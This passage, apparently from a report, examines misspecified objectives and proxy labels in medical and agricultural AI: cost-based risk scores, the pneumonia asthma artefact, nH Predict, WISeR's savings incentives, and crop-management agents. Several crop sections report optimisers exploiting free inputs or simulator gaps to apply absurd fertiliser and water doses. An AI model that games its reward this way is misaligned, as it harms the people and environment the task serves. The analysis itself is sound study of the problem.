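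The experiments so far don't ask patients how they would weigh health against money, though that would be one way to settle the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study a method that corrects a proxy reward using people's preferences between pairs of outcomes. They generate those preferences by computer from a true reward they have already chosen, because collecting enough expert judgements would cost too much. The simulated preferences therefore reflect the researchers' own weighting of health against money, plus some random noise.

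### Does political cost belong in a public health goal?

The pandemic result depends even more on what one counts as harm. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a proxy reward that differs from the true reward only in leaving out political cost. If training on the proxy raised the proxy score, as intended, then illness and restrictions taken together cannot have got worse, and the whole fall in the true reward from −12.26 to −29.57 must come from political cost. Someone who gives political cost no weight would judge the same policy an improvement on what governments did.

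There is a good case for giving no weight to the political cost of acting early. An epidemic grows fastest when few people have noticed it, so a government that waits for visible signs of illness will usually act too late, and a penalty for acting early rewards that delay. If the cost is only that ministers become unpopular, it falls on them and not on the people whose health is at stake, and a public health adviser shouldn't trade lives against it. When useful rules are unpopular, it is better to explain them.

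On the other hand, public health measures work only if people follow them. Rules that seem pointless reduce the trust a government may need later, and unrest can also do harm. The simulator cannot represent this because its residents obey the rules 99% of the time in each hour, however long the restrictions last and however few people are ill. If residents became less willing to comply, early restrictions might lead to more infections later, and a reward that counted only health would then discourage early restrictions even without a political term. People also value their freedom for its own sake, and a government that closes schools on the advice of a program should give parents a reason they can check.

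It is probably best to leave unpopularity out of the reward and directly count the harms it stands for, such as lost trust, lower compliance and the burden of the rules. Political cost is a poor proxy for these harms because the right policy can be unpopular. Kompella and colleagues avoided the question by leaving politics out of their reward, though they warn that the choice of pandemic policy is highly polarising.

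Accounts also differ on what the trained policy does. Pan and colleagues describe early restrictions that keep the average level low, which might suit most residents quite well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a policy that keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected, which would put a heavy burden on residents for little benefit. Penalising restrictions more heavily in the proxy could fix that problem without any mention of politics. The two teams trained different networks, so both descriptions may be accurate.

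### How far to trust a simulator

The insulin simulator has a stronger basis than the epidemic one because its virtual patients come from a distribution that clinical trials have validated. Pan and colleagues say the simulated town is based on data from Austin, Texas, but Kompella and colleagues used Austin records only for the timing of hospital stays and deaths. They adjusted the rate of spread so that deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden, and they give "best guess" as the source for how often people meet in each kind of place. They say that anyone using the simulator for real decisions would first have to fit it to the community in question, with help from local experts.

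Some of the simplifications exaggerate the danger. The virtual patients never eat something sweet when their glucose falls, though real patients commonly do. A real patient whose pump was withholding insulin would feel ill and probably switch it off or see a doctor. No government would have to follow a program's advice every day. Other simplifications, such as the residents' constant obedience, understate the danger.

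Researchers have also tried very few rewards. Pan and colleagues tested two proxies for the pandemic and one for insulin. The pandemic proxy that gave illness too little weight did no harm, so even within one simulator the outcome depends on which mistake the designer makes. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2026) note in *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* that reward design has also had little attention in a different kind of epidemic model, where individuals learn how to avoid infection.

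A major advantage of simulators is that researchers can run them for far longer than any clinical trial. Fox and colleagues tested one version of their insulin program in 9,000 ten-day runs, nearly 250 years in total, and found 20 catastrophic failures. They found none in about the first 12 years of that data.

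## Deployed health algorithms that use cost as a stand-in for care

In the simulators, researchers decided whether health or money was the true goal. Builders of a commercial health algorithm make a similar decision when they choose its *label*, the recorded outcome it should predict. An algorithm trained on past records learns whatever best predicts its label, and it has no other information about what its users want. If the label is spending, the algorithm will forecast spending, even if the doctor's screen calls the result a health risk score.

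### A fair forecast of spending

The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is trained to predict a patient's total medical spending for a year from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims data include age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but the algorithm's makers left out race.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 with their later diagnoses, laboratory tests and bills. The hospital automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure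 and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The scores predicted spending almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have passed the algorithm. But if the two groups cost about the same and Black patients have 4.8 illnesses to White patients' 3.8, the health system is spending roughly a fifth less on each illness among Black patients.

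Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care Black patients get. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists but had more emergency care and dialysis, which suggests that some were getting treatment late.

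More data can make this kind of error worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the same case and examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients an algorithm selects. For example, the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic may have little to do with how ill the patient is, but people who live far away probably use less care. Adding distance as a risk factor would improve the forecast of spending and push sick people in remote places further down the list.

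### What changed with the label

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

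| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms did best at predicting its own label, but none did badly on the others. They differed most in which patients they selected, and the share of Black patients nearly doubled when the label changed from cost to illness. A developer who compared the algorithms only on predictive accuracy would therefore have seen little reason to worry about which to use.

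In the same paper, Obermeyer and colleagues also replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a good measure of the size of the problem, but 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve, because the 46.5% calculation uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance.

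Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have had good reasons for some of their choices, and administrative rules also affected who could join. Still, these results warn against assuming that human review will correct for a badly chosen training label.

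The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the training process and input data the same. The new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

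It is less clear what happened to such tools after that. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were planning to use a better label in a future version. The problem went well beyond one company, since an actuarial society's evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in healthcare, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. We can't tell from the planned update or the review how many hospitals now use a corrected score.

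### Why asthma looked like protection

Replacing cost with a health outcome does not always solve the problem. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

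One of the systems produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

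The model and the doctor need different numbers. A model trained on past records estimates the chance of death for a patient with features $x$ under the care that such patients usually received. A doctor who is deciding whether to admit the patient needs to know how much difference admission would make:

$$P(\text{death if sent home} \mid x) - P(\text{death if admitted} \mid x)$$

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die at home, while for other patients the figures are 10% and 12%. The records would show a death rate of about 5% for asthma patients, because almost none of them stayed at home, and at least 10% for everyone else. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with the asthma patients, causing 20 extra deaths for every 100 sent home, compared with two for every 100 other patients.

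More data from the same hospitals would only make the 5% more precise. A standard accuracy test would not expose the problem either, because the test patients with asthma also went to intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The pneumonia model suits a health insurer that wants to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care, but it needs correcting before it can guide treatment.

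The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could read. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could easily fix that error, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other, similar patterns. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method in which each feature has a visible weight, although on one dataset it scored 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.86 for the networks.

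Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate but still readable model from the records of 14,199 of the project's patients, training it on 9,847 and testing it on the rest. The model adds up a risk score for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. It learned the same pattern for asthma, and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw a misleading score, but only after noticing it.

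The team found the rule before using any model on patients, so no patient was harmed. The case still helps explain the cost algorithm. Black patients looked healthier than they were because they had received less care, while asthma patients looked safer than they were because they had received more. In both cases, differences in how the health system had treated people appeared in the model as differences between the people themselves. Choosing a better label could improve the cost algorithm, but death was already a sensible label for pneumonia. The pneumonia data lacked asthma patients whom doctors had sent home, and sending some home just to collect the data would be unethical.

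### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The organisation that pays for care can also bring cost into how an algorithm is used. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In its private version, Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers a largely fixed amount per member, so an insurer generally gains when a member's care costs less.

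UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It bases the estimate on earlier patients' records, so, like the pneumonia model, it learns what happened under past practice. If earlier patients went home when their cover ran out, their short stays may not mean that they had recovered.

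In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken, a former patient, and others sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients, and the proposed class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). They also allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. If that is true, managers had turned a forecast of the average stay into a limit on individual stays. Even if the average were accurate, this limit would cut off many patients too soon, because people who recover slowly need longer.

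UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The best-known number in the case is a 90% "error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, found it circulating again in September in posts that presented the lawsuit as breaking news. The figure comes from the complaint's claim that over 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. This is a poor estimate of how often the tool is wrong, because patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal. If patients appeal ten of every 1,000 denials and win nine, we know that at least nine denials were wrong, but we know very little about the 990 that weren't appealed. A high reversal rate is still a bad sign, since some patients with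 equally strong cases were probably too ill or too tired to appeal.

UnitedHealth tried to have the suit dismissed. In 2025 the judge threw out several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the company had broken its contract, which told members that clinical staff would make these decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the suit had forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information by late September 2026. Because the remaining dispute is mainly about a contract, even a win for the plaintiffs might not establish how accurate the tool was.

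### WISeR and a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare has the opposite incentive. It pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too much, as Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. Until recently, it seldom required prior approval. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot requires prior approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators, and covers patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

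Private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that each company gets a percentage of the savings that CMS attributes to its work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that these savings are calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The contractors who normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

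CMS has good reasons to look for savings. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and a patient who avoids a useless spinal injection is spared its risks as well as its cost. But the payment formula does not distinguish harmless savings from harmful ones. A refused request may end without a paid claim because the treatment was useless, or because a patient who needed it gave up.

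The pilot has three main safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, companies with poor quality scores get less money, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The appeal rule is weaker than it looks. Let $s$ be the company's share of the savings, $c$ the price of the treatment, and $p$ the chance that a patient appeals and wins. Before any quality adjustment, the expected payment for a denial is

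$$s\,c\,(1-p)$$

while an approval brings no savings to share. If the share is 10%, the treatment costs $5,000 and one patient in 20 appeals and wins, the company can expect $475 for each denial, even if all its denials are wrong. For appeals alone to remove the incentive, the company would have to pay a penalty of $9,500 for each one it loses. These figures are invented, and a company may also approve requests because it wants to keep its contract or treat patients properly. But losing the payment for a wrongful denial only takes the company back to what it would have earned by approving the request.

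The best evidence on how the pilot has gone comes from letters CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS released them in October as a result of a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The table is based on Hanson's account.

| Company and state | What CMS wrote | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit for an initial decision was three days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
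| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Cited a rushed start; said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and denial patterns "raise questions" about whether it was following the guidance | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working by an extended deadline; CMS threatened to withhold payments | No written reply in the release |

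Most of these problems look like ordinary incompetence, since a portal that opens late or a letter that never goes out would be a fault under any payment scheme. Only the remark about Virtix's denials suggests the kind of harm one would expect from paying for savings, and CMS had raised a question about those denials without reaching a finding. The letters also cover only the first three months of a pilot that CMS plans to run until the end of 2031.

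The effect on patients is harder to establish. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, respondents reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Cohen (2026), writing for the EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread denials and reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of earlier records. The EFF is campaigning for stronger legal limits on such systems, and reports of harm are not confirmed cases. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

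CMS tells critics that clinicians decide whether to recommend against payment and that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage and payment policy unchanged (The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards*, 2026). In May, however, the GAO concluded that the pilot effectively transfers authority over certain claims to the companies. Medicare's usual contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the companies' decisions (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). CMS and the GAO can both be right, because the written coverage rules may be unchanged while the people applying them have a new incentive. Clinical review is a real protection, but doctors at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied also reviewed an algorithm's suggestions, and they had no known financial stake in agreeing with it.

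The GAO found that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it, but took no view on whether the pilot is good policy. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. As of early December 2026, it is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

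### Oversight or interest

The evidence for an honest oversight is strongest in the care-management case. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programme aimed partly to save money, and say the bias can arise "inadvertently". The manufacturer confirmed their result and helped to fix the bias. The researchers' label experiment also suggests an oversight. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so buyers who cared only about saving money should have preferred an algorithm that predicted avoidable costs. That algorithm would have found more of those costs than the one that predicted total cost (21.5% against 18.7%) and selected more Black patients. Total cost was therefore a poor choice even for those buyers, and the most likely reason for using it is that it was already in the claims data and everyone else used it.

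The pneumonia project was also meant to save money by reducing admissions, but nobody intended its model to send asthma patients home. The team accepted lower accuracy to avoid deploying a model with that error.

The government deliberately chose savings as the basis for payment in WISeR and published the terms. This proxy serves CMS's interest in spending less and gives the companies a direct interest in refusing requests. That doesn't mean anyone intended patients to lose care they need, and the safeguards suggest that CMS foresaw the risk. But a WISeR company that corrected a tendency to refuse too much would lose income, whereas in the care-management case researchers could expect the manufacturer to welcome the correction because a better label cost it little.

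It is not yet clear whether UnitedHealth designed or used nH Predict to shorten patients' stays. The company had an obvious financial reason to prefer short stays, but this alone does not show that it did so. The internal information it has had to hand over may help to settle the question. The most important evidence would be whether managers knew that the predictions were too short for many patients, and what happened to employees who approved a longer stay.

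## Crop management agents and the price of water and fertiliser

In the care-management and WISeR cases, a focus on cost worked against patients, because the easiest way to spend less on people is to give them less care. On a farm, a focus on cost can reduce pollution. A program that accounts for the price of fertiliser and water saves money by applying less of both, and nitrate leaches when a field has too much of both. Experiments on simulated maize show how much this limits leaching and what happens when those prices are left out.

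### How a program learns to farm in a simulator

A crop simulator models a field one day at a time. It uses the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions to calculate how much water each layer of soil holds, how much nitrogen the plants take up and, eventually, how much grain they produce. DSSAT (Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer), one of the two most widely used simulators, normally needs the whole season's fertiliser and irrigation plan before it starts, which doesn't suit a program that has to learn to respond to the weather. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, therefore used an interface that pauses DSSAT every day so that the program can choose its action and get its reward before the simulator moves on. Simulating millions of days takes a few minutes of computing, whereas a real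 maize field usually gives one harvest a year.

Wu and colleagues trained only the fertiliser decisions. The maize experiment by Tao and colleagues, which followed in the same year, added irrigation. Every day their program sees 28 numbers that describe the weather, plants and soil, and picks one of 25 actions: 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare, combined with 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 litres of water per square metre. A neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each simulated day, training moves this estimate towards

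$$r_t + 0.99\,\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the day's reward plus the slightly discounted value of the best action on the next day. The program starts by acting mostly at random. The harvest first improves the estimates for the last days of the season, and over many simulated seasons its value works its way back to the days when fertiliser matters. In an Iowa experiment by Wu and colleagues, the program applied far too much fertiliser during the first 200 seasons and settled down after about 800.

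### Free water and free nitrogen

Over a whole season, the version of the reward that represents profit adds up to

$$0.158\,Y - 0.79\,N - 1.1\,W$$

in dollars per hectare. $Y$ is the grain and $N$ the nitrogen, both in kilograms per hectare, and $W$ is the irrigation water in litres per square metre. Nitrate leaching has a weight of zero. The table compares the growers' guide with the policies that Tao and colleagues trained for Florida under their five sets of weights. The last column gives every policy's profit at normal prices.

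| Prices used in training | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (L/m²) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Grain (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (growers' guide) | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Normal | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | −14,139 |
| Nitrogen at double price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
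| Charge for leaching | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |

The policy trained at normal prices yields a profit of $1,425, which is $1,715 of grain (0.158 × 10,852) minus $158 for nitrogen and $132 for water.

When water was free, the program used 732 litres per square metre instead of 120 and harvested 3.6% more grain. The extra grain was worth $62, and the extra water would have cost $673 at the normal price. Using the extra water still increased the reward, because water was priced at zero. It also increased pollution. Both policies applied 200 kg of nitrogen, but 59 kg leached under the free-water policy, compared with 36 kg under the other, presumably because the surplus water carried more of it out of reach of the roots.

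When nitrogen was free, the program applied 19,920 kg per hectare, about 100 times as much as at normal prices. At a maximum of 160 kg a day, this takes at least 125 days. As urea, it would come to 43 tonnes per hectare, or more than 4 kg on every square metre. Leaching rose from 36 kg to 6,205 kg, and the harvest rose by 13 kg.

The program gained almost nothing from all this fertiliser, even by its own reward. With free nitrogen it scored 1,598. The normal-price policy would score 1,583 by the same formula (the published table has 1,538, apparently with two digits swapped), and most of the $15 difference comes from using slightly less water. The program probably used so much fertiliser because, once the crop has enough nitrogen, doses of zero and 160 kg earn the same reward, so small errors in the network's estimates determine which it chooses. The lack of a penalty for extra fertiliser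 was enough to cause the damage. Unlike the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this program freed no resources for its objective by doing it.

That much fertiliser would almost certainly kill a real crop, so the simulated harvest isn't credible either. The damage also depended on the site. On a simulated field near Zaragoza in Spain, the program with free nitrogen applied 10,640 kg, and none of it leached. Most of it was presumably still in the soil or lost to the air when the season ended, and the reward didn't cover anything after that.

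### Why the profit-only policy polluted less

The policy trained on profit alone had no term for pollution in its reward, yet it leached 36 kg of nitrate, 83% less than the 213 kg under the growers' guide, and harvested slightly more grain. Adding a charge for leaching did not reduce this further, as the policy trained with the charge leached 39 kg. On the reward that included the charge, that policy scored 1,651 and the profit-only policy scored 1,673. Training had therefore not found the best policy for that reward, so we can learn little from the 3 kg difference. A charge could still help in other fields, which may have more leaching left to prevent once the obvious waste has gone.

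The profit-only policy saved both fertiliser and water, and Tao and colleagues tested each half separately. Trained irrigation with the guide's fertiliser plan earned $1,351, while trained fertiliser with the guide's irrigation earned $1,062. They report only the scores for these combinations, but if each half used the same amounts as before, the leaching calculated from them is about 182 kg and 56 kg respectively. Most of the extra profit came from saving water, but most of the fall in pollution came from the fertiliser plan. That plan on its own raised profit by only $78, so the financial reason to pollute less was fairly small.

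The timing of fertiliser matters as well as the quantity. In a Florida experiment without irrigation, Wu and colleagues compared a trained policy with a standard single dose given when the maize has five leaves. Both applied 80 kg of nitrogen, but 33 kg leached under the trained policy and 65 kg under the single dose. The trained policy's plants also weighed 35% more at maturity. The reward penalised leaching, but each kilogram leached offset only one kilogram of plant matter, so nearly all of the incentive came from growth.

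A price on nitrogen also sets an upper limit on the dose. Suppose the first kilogram of nitrogen adds 40 kg of grain and each further kilogram adds 0.2 kg less, until at 200 kg the crop stops responding. At Tao and colleagues' prices, a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, so the most profitable dose is 175 kg. At double the price, it is 150 kg. If nitrogen is free, 200 kg, 2,000 kg and 20,000 kg are equally profitable. Even a low price is therefore much better than none because it rules out absurd doses, but it reduces ordinary doses only slightly.

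Discounting probably made the program apply even less nitrogen, because a kilogram applied 100 days before harvest has to add nearly 14 kg of grain to be worth its price, compared with 5 kg without discounting.

### Prices that are too high or too low

A program may learn to do nothing if it is charged for water and fertiliser immediately but rewarded for the harvest only months later. Tao and colleagues' program uses 28 numbers as input, of which farmers can readily obtain only 12. When they trained a program on those 12 alone, every version ended up applying no fertiliser and no water. They solved this by training a second network to copy the actions of the program that used all 28. The second network earned $1,408 with 37 kg of leaching, almost the same as the original.

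The problem persists in *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to manage crops in three simulators. When inputs had a price, models trained without written reasoning before each decision often got stuck doing almost nothing. With reasoning, the main model learned to farm, but it still needed to know the state of the field. It scored 0.94 when the researchers hid the soil's water and nutrient levels, compared with 4.4 to 5.4 on other versions of the test. Pricing inputs can only discourage waste if the model can tell whether the crop needs more.

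A program that does nothing adds little nitrate to the water, but the farmer may lose much of the crop. Growing maize without replacing nutrients also depletes the soil over many years, which a one-season reward does not count.

A price that is too low looks more likely in practice than one that is too high. The form of Tao and colleagues' reward is still common in 2026. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, uses the same formula for a newer maize program, with the same weights for grain, nitrogen and water. Others keep the form but use very different prices. The table converts four rewards into kilograms of grain so that they can be compared regardless of currency.

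| Reward | 1 kg of nitrogen | 1 L/m² of irrigation | 1 kg of leached nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, profit | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Tao and colleagues, charge for leaching | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Gui and colleagues, profit | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *Agri-SCHOLAR* | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

Water is about 140 times cheaper in Gui and colleagues' reward than in Tao and colleagues'. Irrigating with 500 litres per square metre lowers the reward by as much as losing 25 kg of grain would, which is close to the free-water case. Gui and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing methods, and they warn against using its policies on farms without field validation and local advice. They also include other objectives, one of which penalises water use more heavily. Still, "profit" in such a reward does not mean that the program conserves water.

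Nitrogen is cheap in *Agri-SCHOLAR* for a different reason. The paper uses the subsidised price that South Asian farmers pay. A subsidy that makes fertiliser affordable also weakens the incentive not to waste it, for both farmers and programs. Water is similarly underpriced where growers share an aquifer, because the cost of pumping doesn't include what their neighbours lose.

One response is to set the price above what the farmer pays. *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021), an early environment for training software to manage wheat, uses a single number to set the price of fertiliser in kilograms of grain. A value of about 1 matched Dutch prices at the time, and the researchers recommend a higher one to reduce environmental damage. When they tested a value of 10, their program scored higher than the standard three-dose schedule in three of four test years, but it produced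 less grain in two of the four.

### Agri-SCHOLAR's shadow costs

*Agri-SCHOLAR* subtracts environmental penalties from profit using *shadow costs*, which are prices assigned to harms that have no market price. In dollars adjusted for local purchasing power, it charges $1.24 per kilogram of leached nitrogen, $0.75 per millimetre of water that drains below the roots (a millimetre is one litre per square metre) and $7.47 per kilogram of carbon lost from the soil. It also charges for waterlogging and for nitrogen beyond what the crop can use. The carbon price comes from published estimates of the cost of climate damage. The researchers describe the leaching and drainage prices as model parameters and hope to learn better ones from data.

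The system's predecessor, *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026), had a much narrower objective. It used language models to plan a season for the largest possible grain yield, without counting the cost of inputs. For the drought year of 2019, one version spread 5,000 kg of manure per hectare, tilled the soil deeply and harvested 7,988 kg. Another sowed a month earlier and harvested 8,825 kg. Five tonnes of manure isn't an absurd amount, but the objective didn't require the planner to check whether it was worth the expense.

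*Agri-SCHOLAR* uses a language model and a separate optimiser instead of reinforcement learning. Each week, the language model reads information about the farm and local farming advice, then sets limits on the doses of fertiliser and water. The optimiser searches within those limits, simulating each candidate plan through to harvest in APSIM, the other widely used crop simulator. The system issues only the current week's advice and repeats the process a week later. It uses the weather so far, a deliberately imperfect seven-day forecast and, for the rest of the season, the weather of a similar past year.

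The researchers simulated 11 maize seasons, from 2015 to 2025, at an irrigated site and a rain-fed site, and compared the results with the region's standard advice. Average yield rose by 15% at the irrigated site and 22% at the rain-fed one. Nitrate leaching and drainage both fell by about 53% at the irrigated site. At the rain-fed site, the total environmental charge fell by only 3%, probably because most of the drainage there comes from rain, which no program can control.

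These gains came with higher production costs at both sites, but the extra grain was worth several times the increase. In 2023, the system applied 180 kg of nitrogen as urea, more than the 150 kg in the standard advice, yet less nitrate leached. It split the urea into three doses that followed the crop's growth and irrigated once, during a dry spell, whereas the standard plan irrigates six times regardless of the weather.

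That comparison is a little unfair to farmers. By the fourth week of the 2023 season, 332 mm of rain had fallen, but the simulated farmer still irrigated because the standard advice said to. A real farmer might well have skipped that irrigation, so the improvement over actual practice is probably smaller.

It is also uncertain how much the shadow costs contributed, since the researchers report no version without them. The charge for leaching can't have been a strong incentive, because average leaching of 22.5 kg cost $28 per hectare, out of a profit of about $7,000. Drainage cost about $183. A millimetre of irrigation water cost $0.12 to apply and a further $0.75 if it drained away, so water that drained away cost about seven times as much as water that didn't. Since nitrate leaves the field with the water, the drainage charge may have done more to reduce leaching than the leaching charge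 did.

### What happened without limits

The researchers also ran the irrigated site with no upper limits on fertiliser or water, leaving the reward unchanged. Average profit fell by 76%, production costs rose more than ninefold, and four of the 11 seasons made a loss. In the worst season, 2019, the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about six metres of irrigation water in the first week. Over the season, 3,271 kg of nitrate leached. The harvest was 6,927 kg, the same as with limits, but the farm lost $2,887 per hectare instead of earning $6,571.

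This result resembles the free-nitrogen one in Florida but has a different cause. *Agri-SCHOLAR*'s reward deducted charges for nitrogen, water, leaching and drainage. Under the actual weather, the environmental charges alone reached about $4,800, so the plan scored disastrously on the objective. The optimiser chose it because the simulator predicted a profit of about $6,400 under the assumed weather.

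The researchers attribute this to the optimiser exploiting gaps in the simulator and the forecast. A large early dose is risky if heavy rain follows, and the assumed weather can make that risk look small. APSIM also leaves out some of the harm, such as the ammonia injury that urea can cause to a germinating seed close by.

Poor searching may also be part of the explanation. At the start of a season, the optimiser tries only about 90 plans per round, and with no upper limits many will contain enormous doses. The $6,400 it predicted was less than the version with limits actually earned that year. A better optimiser would probably have found a plan with modest doses that scored higher even in the flawed simulation, although it might also have found subtler flaws to exploit.

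The two cases differ in whether a more capable system would do less harm. In Florida, a better program with free nitrogen would still have no incentive to use less of it, so the remedy is to change the objective. With *Agri-SCHOLAR*'s reward, a better forecast, simulator and search should reduce the damage. Until those improvements exist, limiting what the system can do is a sensible precaution.

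In another test, the researchers replaced the language model's weekly limits with simpler, fixed ones taken from the standard advice, and these still prevented nearly all of the extreme damage. Leaching averaged 23.9 kg, compared with 22.5 kg for the full system and 473 kg without limits. Profit was 2.5% higher than with the full system, but total environmental charges were 20% higher. Some of the recommendations were also impractical, such as a dose of 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which no farmer could spread evenly, or 190 kg at planting, when seedlings can use very little. The language model's limits prevented such recommendations.

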